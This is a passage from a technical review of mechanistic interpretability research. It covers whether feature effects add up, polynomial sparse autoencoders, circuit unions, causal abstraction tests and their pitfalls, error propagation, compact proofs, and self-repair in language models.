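| Naming the indirect object ("Mary") | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Comparing two numbers | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

Single effects therefore explain about 92% to 98% of the variance in these cases, which is surprisingly high given that the features pass through many nonlinear layers.

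Part of the reason may be that the later layers respond almost linearly to any change of this size. To test whether the features themselves matter, Ma and colleagues rotated the coordinates to replace the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them. The mixtures span the same space and add up to the same total, so only the division into parts differs.

The SAE features had a lower median residual than the random mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the residual was 0.0218 with the features and 0.1196 with the mixtures. So how well single effects predict a joint effect depends on the choice of parts. But random mixtures are a weak baseline, and for comparing numbers in Mistral they did almost as well as the features, with a residual of 0.0656 compared to 0.0646.

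The usual measure of an SAE's quality, reconstruction accuracy, doesn't capture whether effects add up. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of a smaller Gemma model and found that reconstruction accuracy was almost unrelated to how often a sum of single effects predicted the wrong direction of change. The additivity residual correlated moderately with these errors (0.27 to 0.43).

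### The gain from pairs

Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of the 16 features improved the predictions in all 18 cases. Ma and colleagues measured this by rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of subsets that they hadn't used for fitting. It rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959 on average. A formula with 120 randomly chosen three-way terms instead of the pairs did worse, so the improvement isn't just due to having more terms.

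The gain is small because single effects already rank the subsets almost correctly. The gain was much larger in a steering experiment, where Ma and colleagues added feature directions to Llama's activations instead of removing features that were already active. They took 16 directions from earlier work, each for a different layer, and measured how combinations of them changed the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Single effects left 64% of the variance unexplained. Adding pair terms lowered this to 39% and raised rank fidelity from 0.5874 to 0.7790.

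This experiment differs from the first in several ways, and it's hard to tell which matters most. For example, the directions enter at different layers, so the model processes an early direction together with all the later ones. The measures also differ, since accuracy changes only when an answer changes, whereas a logit can change gradually.

The gain also varied by subject. Rank fidelity rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law, and it fell slightly in three of the other twelve subjects. With only 100 questions per subject, the 120 pair terms may have partly fitted noise.

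Other researchers have had more success with simple addition. According to *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), adding two steering directions works reliably if they are nearly at right angles and each is added at a suitable layer and strength. A direction for language combined well with one for bypassing a model's refusals, but less reliably with one for conciseness when the directions were added at later layers.

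### Why a small residual doesn't make a model additive

Most of the small residuals come from fairly late layers. At the earliest layers that Ma and colleagues tested, the median residuals for copying names, recalling facts and naming the indirect object were between 0.11 and 0.28. The residual fell towards later layers in eight of nine comparisons. Random mixtures showed the same trend, so part of the decrease comes from having less computation after the chosen layer. If all of that computation were linear, the residual would be 0 for any choice of parts.

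A small residual is therefore evidence about the computation from one layer onwards, but not about how the features arose. For example, the effects of the lookup features for addition could add up perfectly at the layer where the features appear, even though each feature depends on an earlier AND of two digits.

The procedure also changes the activations at only one token position, so it can't reveal interactions between features at different positions. Some behaviours depend on these interactions, as when an attention head matches a query at one position with a key at another.

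The residual also depends on the size of the intervention. For number comparison in the smaller Gemma model, it rose from 0.046 with 6 features to 0.087 with 20. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine cases. This is expected of a smooth function, which is closer to linear over a short distance.

Ma and colleagues fit new single effects for every prompt, so even with a residual of 0, a feature could have different effects on different prompts. Hoang and colleagues removed the same SAE features in many contexts and found that few had a consistent effect on the logits. Features for fixed information, such as a factual attribute, had more consistent effects than features for operations that depend on the context. A catalogue that lists one effect per feature could therefore fail even if the effects add up on every prompt.

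### Products of features

An ordinary SAE rebuilds an activation vector as a sum. If it has features for "star" and "coffee", it can add their directions, but it needs a separate feature to represent Starbucks. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, give the decoder products of features as well:

x̂ = b + Σ a_i d_i + λ₂ Σ a_i a_j d_ij + λ₃ Σ a_i a_j a_k d_ijk

The direction d_ij contributes only if features i and j are both active, and d_ijk contributes only if i, j and k are all active. λ₂ and λ₃ control the weight of the products, and setting both to 0 gives an ordinary SAE. The encoder, which computes the activations a_i, doesn't change.

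A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a direction for each. PolySAE instead learns a short list of numbers, typically 64, for each feature. It multiplies the lists for features i and j entry by entry, then applies a shared matrix to the result to get the direction d_ij. For GPT-2 small, this adds only about 3% to the number of parameters.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAEs with ordinary SAEs in four models of up to 2 billion parameters, using three types of SAE. They tested how well a single feature could identify, for example, the language of a text or a person's profession. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 8 percentage points higher with PolySAEs. The gains ranged from 12.3 points in GPT-2 small to 0.7 in Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. The distance between a feature's activations on different classes of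 text was typically 2 to 10 times as large.

However, the products did not make reconstruction more accurate. The error was lower than an ordinary SAE's in only three of twelve comparisons. The results suggest that products lead to more useful features, but are not evidence that the activations contain products that a sum cannot represent.

The strengths of the learned products had almost no correlation with how often the two features occur together (0.06, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE features). A language model rated how well 70,000 of the pairs matched the concept that their two features suggest, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1. Besides "star" and "coffee", the examples include "genetic" and "mod" for genetic modification.

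Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 small towards 27 such concepts. When steered with PolySAE's features for "Canada" and "oil", the model named a controversial pipeline "Keystone XL", while the corresponding directions from an ordinary SAE produced "Trans Mountain". PolySAE's directions worked better for 21 of the 27 concepts. But they added only d_i + d_j, the sum of the two feature directions, without the product direction d_ij. The experiment is therefore evidence for PolySAE's individual features and doesn't test its interactions.

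PolySAE describes how features combine to form the activations of one layer, while the additivity residual measures how their effects combine in later layers. Even a perfect polynomial dictionary could therefore have a large residual.

### Joining two circuits

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) also tried to combine whole circuits, using a transformer with 58 million parameters that they trained to edit strings of symbols. For each of ten operations, they looked for a circuit, a small set of activations that could perform the operation with all other activations fixed at their averages. They then took the union of pairs of circuits, keeping every activation that belonged to either one.

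Given "A B C", the operation "repeat" returns "A B C A B C", "reverse" returns "C B A", and "echo" returns "A B C C". The "repeat" circuit got 6% of the "echo" problems right and the "reverse" circuit got none, but the union of the two circuits got 78% right.

This ability is new for the circuits, but running one operation after the other doesn't explain it. Repeating and then reversing "A B C" gives "C B A C B A", as does reversing and then repeating, whereas "echo" gives "A B C C". Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the union moves the activations towards a form that the model can already handle. A simpler possibility is that the full model, which scores 99.9% on "echo", uses parts of both circuits for this task, and the union restores enough of those parts to perform it.

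One could not have predicted this success from the two operations, and other unions failed. The "echo" circuit alone scored 93% on "echo", but its union with the "reverse" circuit scored only 6%. Adding the "swap" circuit to the "reverse" circuit lowered accuracy on "reverse" from 96% to 45%. The parameter decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues trains its parts to avoid this kind of interference.

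A union also records little about how components are connected or in what order they run. For the small program that adds one and doubles, the union of the two components is the same set whichever runs first. When researchers take a union inside a trained model, the model supplies the order and the connections. The experiment then tests whether the chosen components are enough for a task, but doesn't explain how they perform it.

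Including the connections in each circuit helps only partly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, studied two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. They joined a circuit for addition and subtraction with one for multiplication and division, then compared the union with a circuit found directly on the two-step problems. The two shared 69 of their 100 most important connections. But the two one-step circuits shared 51 of their top 100 with each other, so much of the overlap may come from connections used for arithmetic in general.

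Wang and colleagues then used the circuits to decide which layers should get more trainable parameters during fine-tuning. Accuracy on two-step problems was 67.2% with the directly found circuit, 65.5% with the union and 62.3% with randomly chosen layers, so the union was a reasonable guide to where the model needed to change. They did not run the union by itself on the two-step problems, which would have been a more direct test. Solving these problems requires passing the result of the subtraction, 16, on to the multiplication. Neither one-step task requires this connection, so there is no particular reason to expect the union to contain it.

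### Joining 39 speech circuits

The largest union of circuits so far is in *CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026), which started with 39 circuits from the speech model HuBERT, each of which detects one English vowel or consonant. A plain union of two vowel circuits worked much worse than running them separately. Some circuits keep 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, so the denser circuit in a union dominates. A weight that one circuit needs can also interfere with the other.

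Their method rescales the circuits to balance their densities, then goes through the model one weight matrix or set of connections at a time. It merges two circuits' versions only if neither circuit's F1 score falls by more than 0.02. The method then combines pairs of circuits into groups of four, then eight, and so on, and records what each group shares in a tree. If a later merge fails, the smaller groups keep what they already share. For the 15 vowels, accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 82.3% for separate circuits and 77.9% when Wei and colleagues added one circuit at a time.

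The merged circuits transcribed syllables of one consonant and one vowel, which no single circuit could do. Accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.0% when the same system used separate circuits. At least some of the circuits shared 99.5% of the matrices, and all of them shared 30.3%.

Wei and colleagues built the syllable system's explicit wiring themselves. Another circuit determines whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. The system then identifies the two sounds with the vowel and consonant modules and puts them in that order. The separate circuits do slightly better in the same arrangement, so the ability to transcribe syllables comes from this added wiring, and the unions only make the system more compact.

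## Testing whether the parts and wiring are the model's own

Wei and colleagues knew how their speech circuits fit together because they had built the wiring themselves. For a trained network, a diagram of parts and wiring is a hypothesis. A wrong diagram may predict the same outputs as the right one, just as the two programs for 2x + 2 give the same results, so we have to look inside the network to tell which diagram is right.

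Causal abstraction is the main formal framework for this. Researchers write the hypothesis as an algorithm with named variables and match each variable to a part of the network. If the hypothesis is right, changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network.

### An interchange intervention on an addition task

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the test with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it follows this algorithm:

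s = x + y,  w = z,  output = s + w

They also guess that one location in the network, L₁, holds s and that another, L₂, holds w.

An interchange intervention replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input. Let (1, 2, 3) be the base input and (4, 5, 6) the source. In the algorithm, s is 3 on the base and 9 on the source, so replacing it changes the answer from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. To do the same in the network, we run it on the source and record the activations at L₁. We then run it on the base, replacing its activations at L₁ with the recorded ones. The network passes if it also answers 12. Swapping California features for Texas features in an attribution graph was a similar test.

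If the network fails, an answer of 15 suggests that L₁ holds the sum of all three numbers, and an answer of 6 suggests that the network doesn't use L₁ at all.

A single pass is weak evidence, though. In this example each source number is 3 larger than the base number, so the answer is 12 whichever two numbers L₁ adds. The source (4, 6, 9) separates the possibilities:

| What L₁ holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 6, 9) |
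|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

The full test therefore requires the network and the algorithm to give the same answer for every pair of base and source inputs, which is a million pairs for numbers from 0 to 9. In practice, researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on which the two answers match.

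### The definition of causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the algorithm H and the network N as causal models, in which each variable has a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm a group of network variables and a function that translates the group's values into values of that variable. The groups can't overlap, and some network variables may belong to none of them.

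Together, these functions form a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. Let N_i be the state of the network after an intervention i, and let ω(i) be the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. H is a constructive abstraction of N if

τ(N_i) = H_ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. This is another commuting condition. Intervening on the network and translating the result must lead to the same state as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. The alignment is an essential part of the definition. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions doesn't by itself reveal where the network represents each variable.

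Networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore apply an invertible map φ to the activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and map the result back with φ⁻¹. In the standard method, distributed alignment search, φ is a rotation trained to make the interventions match the algorithm as often as possible.

### A network that only partly passes

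Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this search on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 (x, y and z) without errors. They could find x, y and z separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11.

In between, none of the three hypotheses about the order of addition was fully accurate. The most accurate was that the network adds x and y first, probably because the model has access to x but not z when it processes y. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network represents different quantities on different inputs. They propose combining several algorithms and assigning each input to one that fits it. With this approach, requiring higher accuracy means explaining fewer inputs.

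The hypothesis that the network adds all three numbers in one step passed perfectly at every layer. It is also the least informative hypothesis, because its only intermediate variable is the answer itself, so swapping everything that affects the answer is enough to pass. High accuracy is therefore informative only if the algorithm has intermediate steps that could have failed the test.

### Matching every mechanism

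Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, extend Tull's earlier work on compositional models to causal abstraction. They describe the ordinary notion as agreement on queries, such as "what is the output if we set s to 9?". Each query Q_H about the algorithm has a counterpart Q_N for the network, and the two must satisfy

Q_H ∘ τ = τ ∘ Q_N

A query usually involves a whole diagram of components, so this equation compares the results of complete runs. Lorenz and Tull's stronger notion, component-level abstraction, also requires an equation for every component c of the algorithm:

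c ∘ τ = τ ∘ π(c)

Here π(c) is a diagram built from the network's own components. For the component that adds x and y, researchers would have to find the parts of the network that turn the network's representations of x and y into the activations at L₁. Running these parts and translating the result into a number must give the same answer as translating the two representations into numbers and adding those numbers.

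A network can satisfy the first equation without the second. Suppose its last step computes L₁ + L₂ + u − v, where u and v are both copies of x. If we intervene only on the inputs, on L₁ or on L₂, the copies cancel and the network agrees with the algorithm. But the network's last step also takes u and v, while the algorithm's last step takes only s and w. If the alignment leaves out u and v, no diagram of network parts can compute the output from L₁ and L₂ alone. Ablating u reveals the mismatch. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network then outputs 5, which we can't predict from the algorithm.

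A compositional explanation needs the stronger notion because it has to derive the behaviour of the whole from descriptions of the parts. Agreement on queries supports the algorithm as a summary of what happens when we change its variables, but agreement on components also ties each step to particular parts of the network, so we know which parts to examine or replace to change that step. Gauderis and colleagues note that their syntactic refinement, which replaces components with diagrams of smaller ones, corresponds to the strict version of the stronger notion, in which τ changes nothing.

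For causal models, Lorenz and Tull prove that the stronger notion is equivalent to certain conditions on how the alignment groups the network's variables. They leave open how often typical examples of causal abstraction meet these conditions. The experiments on GPT-2 small tested only the ordinary notion.

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Even the ordinary notion depends on which maps φ we allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible map, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

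1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values from actual inputs, as interchange interventions do. The second and third conditions explain roughly why it holds. Since the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table and extract any variable of the algorithm. After the swap, the inverse map can output whichever activations make the network produce the answer the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation the hypothesis attributes to the network.

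Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using invertible neural networks as φ. One task was to name the indirect object, as in the sentence about Mary and John. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. In language models with random weights, the trained maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, although these models can't do the task at all. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

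On a second task, which compares two pairs of vectors, complex maps reached over 80% in a small network with random weights. With linear maps, the intermediate variables were hard to locate in the third layer, which had looked like a finding, but with nonlinear maps all three layers did about equally well. One algorithm stayed at around 50% with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to maps that were too small. So training may not find a map even though the theorem guarantees that one exists.

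### Generalisation as a reply

Sutter and colleagues' own results suggest a reply. When they tested a map on names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low. The theorem relies on what they call a form of extreme overfitting and doesn't guarantee that a map will work on new inputs.

Building on this point, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it. It compares the theorem to older arguments in philosophy that almost any physical system implements any computation. But a true claim about implementation need not explain anything. We rarely want to understand only a fixed list of answers, and a good explanation should also help us predict what the system will do in new situations.

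Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If the child uses a general algorithm, it should also work when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. There is no reason to expect this of an algorithm that matches the child's behaviour only through an elaborate translation of the original pictures. The paper cites evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how a model handles variations of a task.

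On this reply, accuracy on new pairs of familiar inputs is no longer enough for a successful test. The inputs should also differ from the training examples in ways that are irrelevant to the algorithm, such as new names. The reply leaves open how far the alignment has to generalise, which depends on what we want to predict.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this if there is reason to think the network encodes the variables linearly. They found that the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's real ability more closely during training, but they couldn't justify the restriction formally. There is also growing evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly, which linear maps would miss.

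### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that linear maps aren't safe either. They imagine an English language model with an extra neuron that is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 if feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

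Suppose the verb-number direction has the value −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman", and that negative values lead to "is" and positive values to "are". In coordinates for gender and verb number, the two subjects are at (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). We intervene along the diagonal between the two axes, with "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source. The difference between them is (2, 0), and its part along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this to the base gives (0, 0.5), and the model switches from "is" to "are". The intervention created a connection that the network doesn't have, which makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb.

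Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, and they found them in real models. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B added two-digit numbers. A plausible hypothesis is that the model has a variable for carrying a one. If so, replacing the variable's value in the base, 27 + 64, with its value from the source, 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone couldn't reliably find this variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates could.

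They then ablated the two dimensions that the map had found. The model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after ablating two random dimensions. The model therefore hardly needs these dimensions to add, even though changing them controls the answer. The same carry signal could also shift the answer by amounts other than ten. The ablation isn't conclusive, because other components sometimes compensate for a missing one, but it is strong evidence against the carry hypothesis for these dimensions.

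An interchange intervention tests whether changing part of the network can produce the right effect, and an ablation tests whether the network needs that part. Researchers can also check where ordinary inputs lie before any intervention. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output.

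### How local errors grow

All these tests start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. Compositional faithfulness starts from the network's components and requires each one's description to be detailed enough to rebuild it. Gauderis and colleagues write that reconstructing the individual components "necessarily recovers global behaviour upon composition". This is true if every reconstruction is exact, but with a tolerance ε, whether global behaviour is recovered depends on how errors propagate through the components.

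Suppose a network runs L components f₁, …, f_L in sequence, and g₁, …, g_L are the reconstructions. Assume that each fₗ is K-Lipschitz, which means that it makes the distance between two inputs at most K times as large. Let a be the value that reaches component l in the original network and b the value that reaches it in the rebuilt one. If eₗ is the error after component l, then

eₗ = ‖fₗ(a) − gₗ(b)‖ ≤ ‖fₗ(a) − fₗ(b)‖ + ‖fₗ(b) − gₗ(b)‖ ≤ K eₗ₋₁ + ε

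The first term is the earlier error, which the component can enlarge by a factor of K. The second is the new error from the reconstruction. Both networks start from the same input, so e₀ = 0, and applying the inequality L times gives

e_L ≤ ε(1 + K + … + K^(L−1)) = ε(K^L − 1)/(K − 1)

for K ≠ 1. With ε = 0.01, K = 2 and L = 10, this limit is 0.01 × 1,023 = 10.23, about a thousand times the error allowed in each component. To guarantee a final error of 0.01, each component would have to match to within about 0.00001.

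The limit can't be improved without further assumptions. If every component doubles its input and every reconstruction doubles its input and adds 0.01, then for input 0 the original network returns 0 and the rebuilt one returns exactly 10.23. The limit depends heavily on K. It is only 0.16 for K = 1.1 and Lε = 0.1 for K = 1, and for K = 0.5 it stays below 0.02 however many components there are. In real networks, errors may also partly cancel.

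The derivation requires gₗ to match fₗ at b, the value that occurs in the rebuilt network. Researchers usually measure the match at a, on activations from the original network. A reconstruction could be perfect on all of those and still be far off at b, which differs from a because of earlier errors. If the match is known only at a, we can compare fₗ(a) and gₗ(b) with gₗ(a) instead and get the same limit, but then the reconstructions have to be K-Lipschitz rather than the original components. Checking each component on the original activations therefore doesn't limit the whole network's error unless we also know how the reconstructions behave nearby. Accumulated errors are also a problem in practice, as with the replacement model that agreed with an 18-layer model on only half of the test prompts.

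### Proofs as a test of understanding

We can ask what an explanation lets us prove about the network, instead of testing it on examples. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer with one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

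The head attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Each increase of one in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Gross and colleagues studied how much understanding this mechanism helps to prove that a model is accurate. They wrote programs that take a model's weights and return an accuracy that the model is certain to reach. Wherever a proof didn't use the exact behaviour of a part, they had to assume the worst case for that part. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

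Running the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. A useful explanation should allow a much shorter proof that still guarantees high accuracy. The table gives averages over the 151 models. Its last column estimates how many free numbers would still be needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions are correct.

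| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Treat the model's paths separately | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use the mechanism | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining parts | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The second proof divides the model into its QK circuit, its OV circuit and the direct path. Because of how these parts combine, checking inputs with at most three different numbers is enough. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third proof is another 16 times shorter but lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more.

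The last two rows differ only in how they combine the parts. Suppose the output is f(x, y) + g(y, z). The cruder method finds the worst cases for f and g separately, but these may require different values of y, which can't occur together. If g depends mostly on y, it is better to move its average for each y into f before finding the worst cases. This doubles the guaranteed accuracy and relies on knowing which parts depend on which numbers.

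More faithful explanations also led to better guarantees. Some proofs assume that the head's attention depends on a single direction, which represents the size of a number. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that fit this assumption more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore regard compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations produced by any method. They mention later work from 2024 and 2025 that uses the approach.

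The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the small remainders in the weights that the explanation doesn't cover. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices. Replacing the whole product with its largest component causes only a small error. But if we simplify each matrix separately and assume the remainders combine in the worst possible way, the bound on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guarantees almost nothing. This resembles the way local errors grow through a chain of components, except that the actual errors here don't accumulate. The difficulty is proving that without multiplying out the matrices.

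Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't accumulate from layer to layer. If so, short proofs will be hard to find for larger networks even when the account of the main mechanism is right. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for the typical case, which would make the remainders easier to handle but would not rule out rare failures.

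## When the wiring must be explained and when one component is enough

Explaining a network's wiring takes far more work than describing one component, and many questions about a model don't require it. A single direction in the activations may be enough to tell whether a prompt asks for something harmful. But we usually need to know how the components interact if we want to predict what the model will do after an edit or on an unusual prompt.

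### Heads that replace other heads

The circuit GPT-2 small uses to predict that John gives a drink to Mary shows how an ablation can mislead. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) identified this circuit and the roles of its heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice in the sentence. Others use this information at the end of the sentence to steer the "name mover" heads away from "John", so that they attend to "Mary" and copy it.

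In a normal run, the three name movers do more than any other heads to raise the right answer directly. But when Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They called the eight most influential replacements backup name movers. In normal runs, four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two favour "John". A description based on normal runs would not predict that these heads help produce "Mary" when the name movers are gone.

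A circuit can perform the task well without including the backup heads. To expose such omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The results were similar when they removed random sets of heads or all heads of one type. But a targeted search found sets whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 87% of the model's original preference for the right name.

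The circuit also includes two induction heads. Induction heads normally help continue a repeated sequence, but here later heads use their output as a pointer to the position of the first "John". The label "induction head" is correct, but their role in this task depends on which components use their output.

### How much the model compensates

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. The researchers used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

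Researchers compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

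When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They define it as

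self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many later heads in several model families, but the amount varied widely across tokens. On some tokens, the model predicted the right answer more strongly without the head.

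Some of this compensation involves no backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its size. If an ablation shrinks the stream, the new factor S′ is smaller, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no other component responds and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

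Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling alone makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling typically compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they consider this figure rough.

Another mechanism is erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This small effect is a fair measure of the head's net contribution. With the name movers, a similarly small effect hides how much the model normally relies on them. To tell the two cases apart, we have to find out which later components respond and how.

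Ablation will still identify most of the important components despite self-repair, because compensation is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires knowing whether a component matters, not exactly how much. Ablation is less reliable for borderline components and for tasks on which the model compensates almost completely.

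### Layers that correct each other

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) later found a related effect in unaltered models. In five of seven model families, what a layer adds to the residual stream tends to point partly opposite to what the previous layer added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup name movers.

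Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the one before it by changing the size of the earlier layer's contribution. When they doubled that contribution, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the model.

The correction is selective. When a layer receives an extra vector v, it may add −v, which cancels v, or 0.5v, which leaves 1.5v in the stream. Patrawala and colleagues found both kinds of response among the main directions of the previous layer's contribution. They suggest, but have not tested, that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove all but "million".

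If they are right, a feature can be active for a concept the model is about to discard. A catalogue would list the feature's activation and the vector it adds, but would not show that the next layer cancels it. Patrawala and colleagues think this cancellation may also be why researchers sometimes have to amplify a feature to ten times its highest observed activation to steer a model.

### New combinations of familiar inputs

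Knowing the wiring also helps predict mistakes on inputs that combine familiar elements in a new way. Because the names circuit relies on detecting which name is repeated, Wang and colleagues expected GPT-2 small to make more mistakes when both names were repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model predicted "John" over "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the usual sentences. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the problem.

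"Copies names" accurately describes the name movers, but to predict this failure, we also need to know that other heads use repetition to determine which name the name movers should avoid. The bracket circuit in the weight-sparse transformers allowed a similar prediction about long lists.

The explanation suggested where the model might fail but didn't predict the error rate. Wang and colleagues found that some heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their account of the circuit doesn't cover. They admit that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

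### Detecting a concept

One direction can be enough to detect a concept. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations x, with examples labelled for the concept. It computes a score

s = w · x + b

and reports the concept if the score is above a threshold. The network has already done the work of producing x, so the probe can be useful even if nobody knows how the network did it. What matters is whether the probe also works on new texts.

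*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared such probes with SAE features at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the ordinary activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts missing from its training data. Single SAE features did much worse. A combination of about 20 features worked on familiar kinds of prompts but generalised less well than the probe on ordinary activations.

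The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. Later that year, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader move away from complete reverse engineering and towards problems where researchers can measure progress. It recommended trying simple methods first. On this approach, explaining the wiring is worth the effort only when a simpler method fails or the question is about the mechanism itself.

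Single neurons can work as detectors without labelled training examples. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the residual stream. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

A successful detector is weaker evidence about how the model works. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare interpretability to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues note that probes, SAEs and even causal methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

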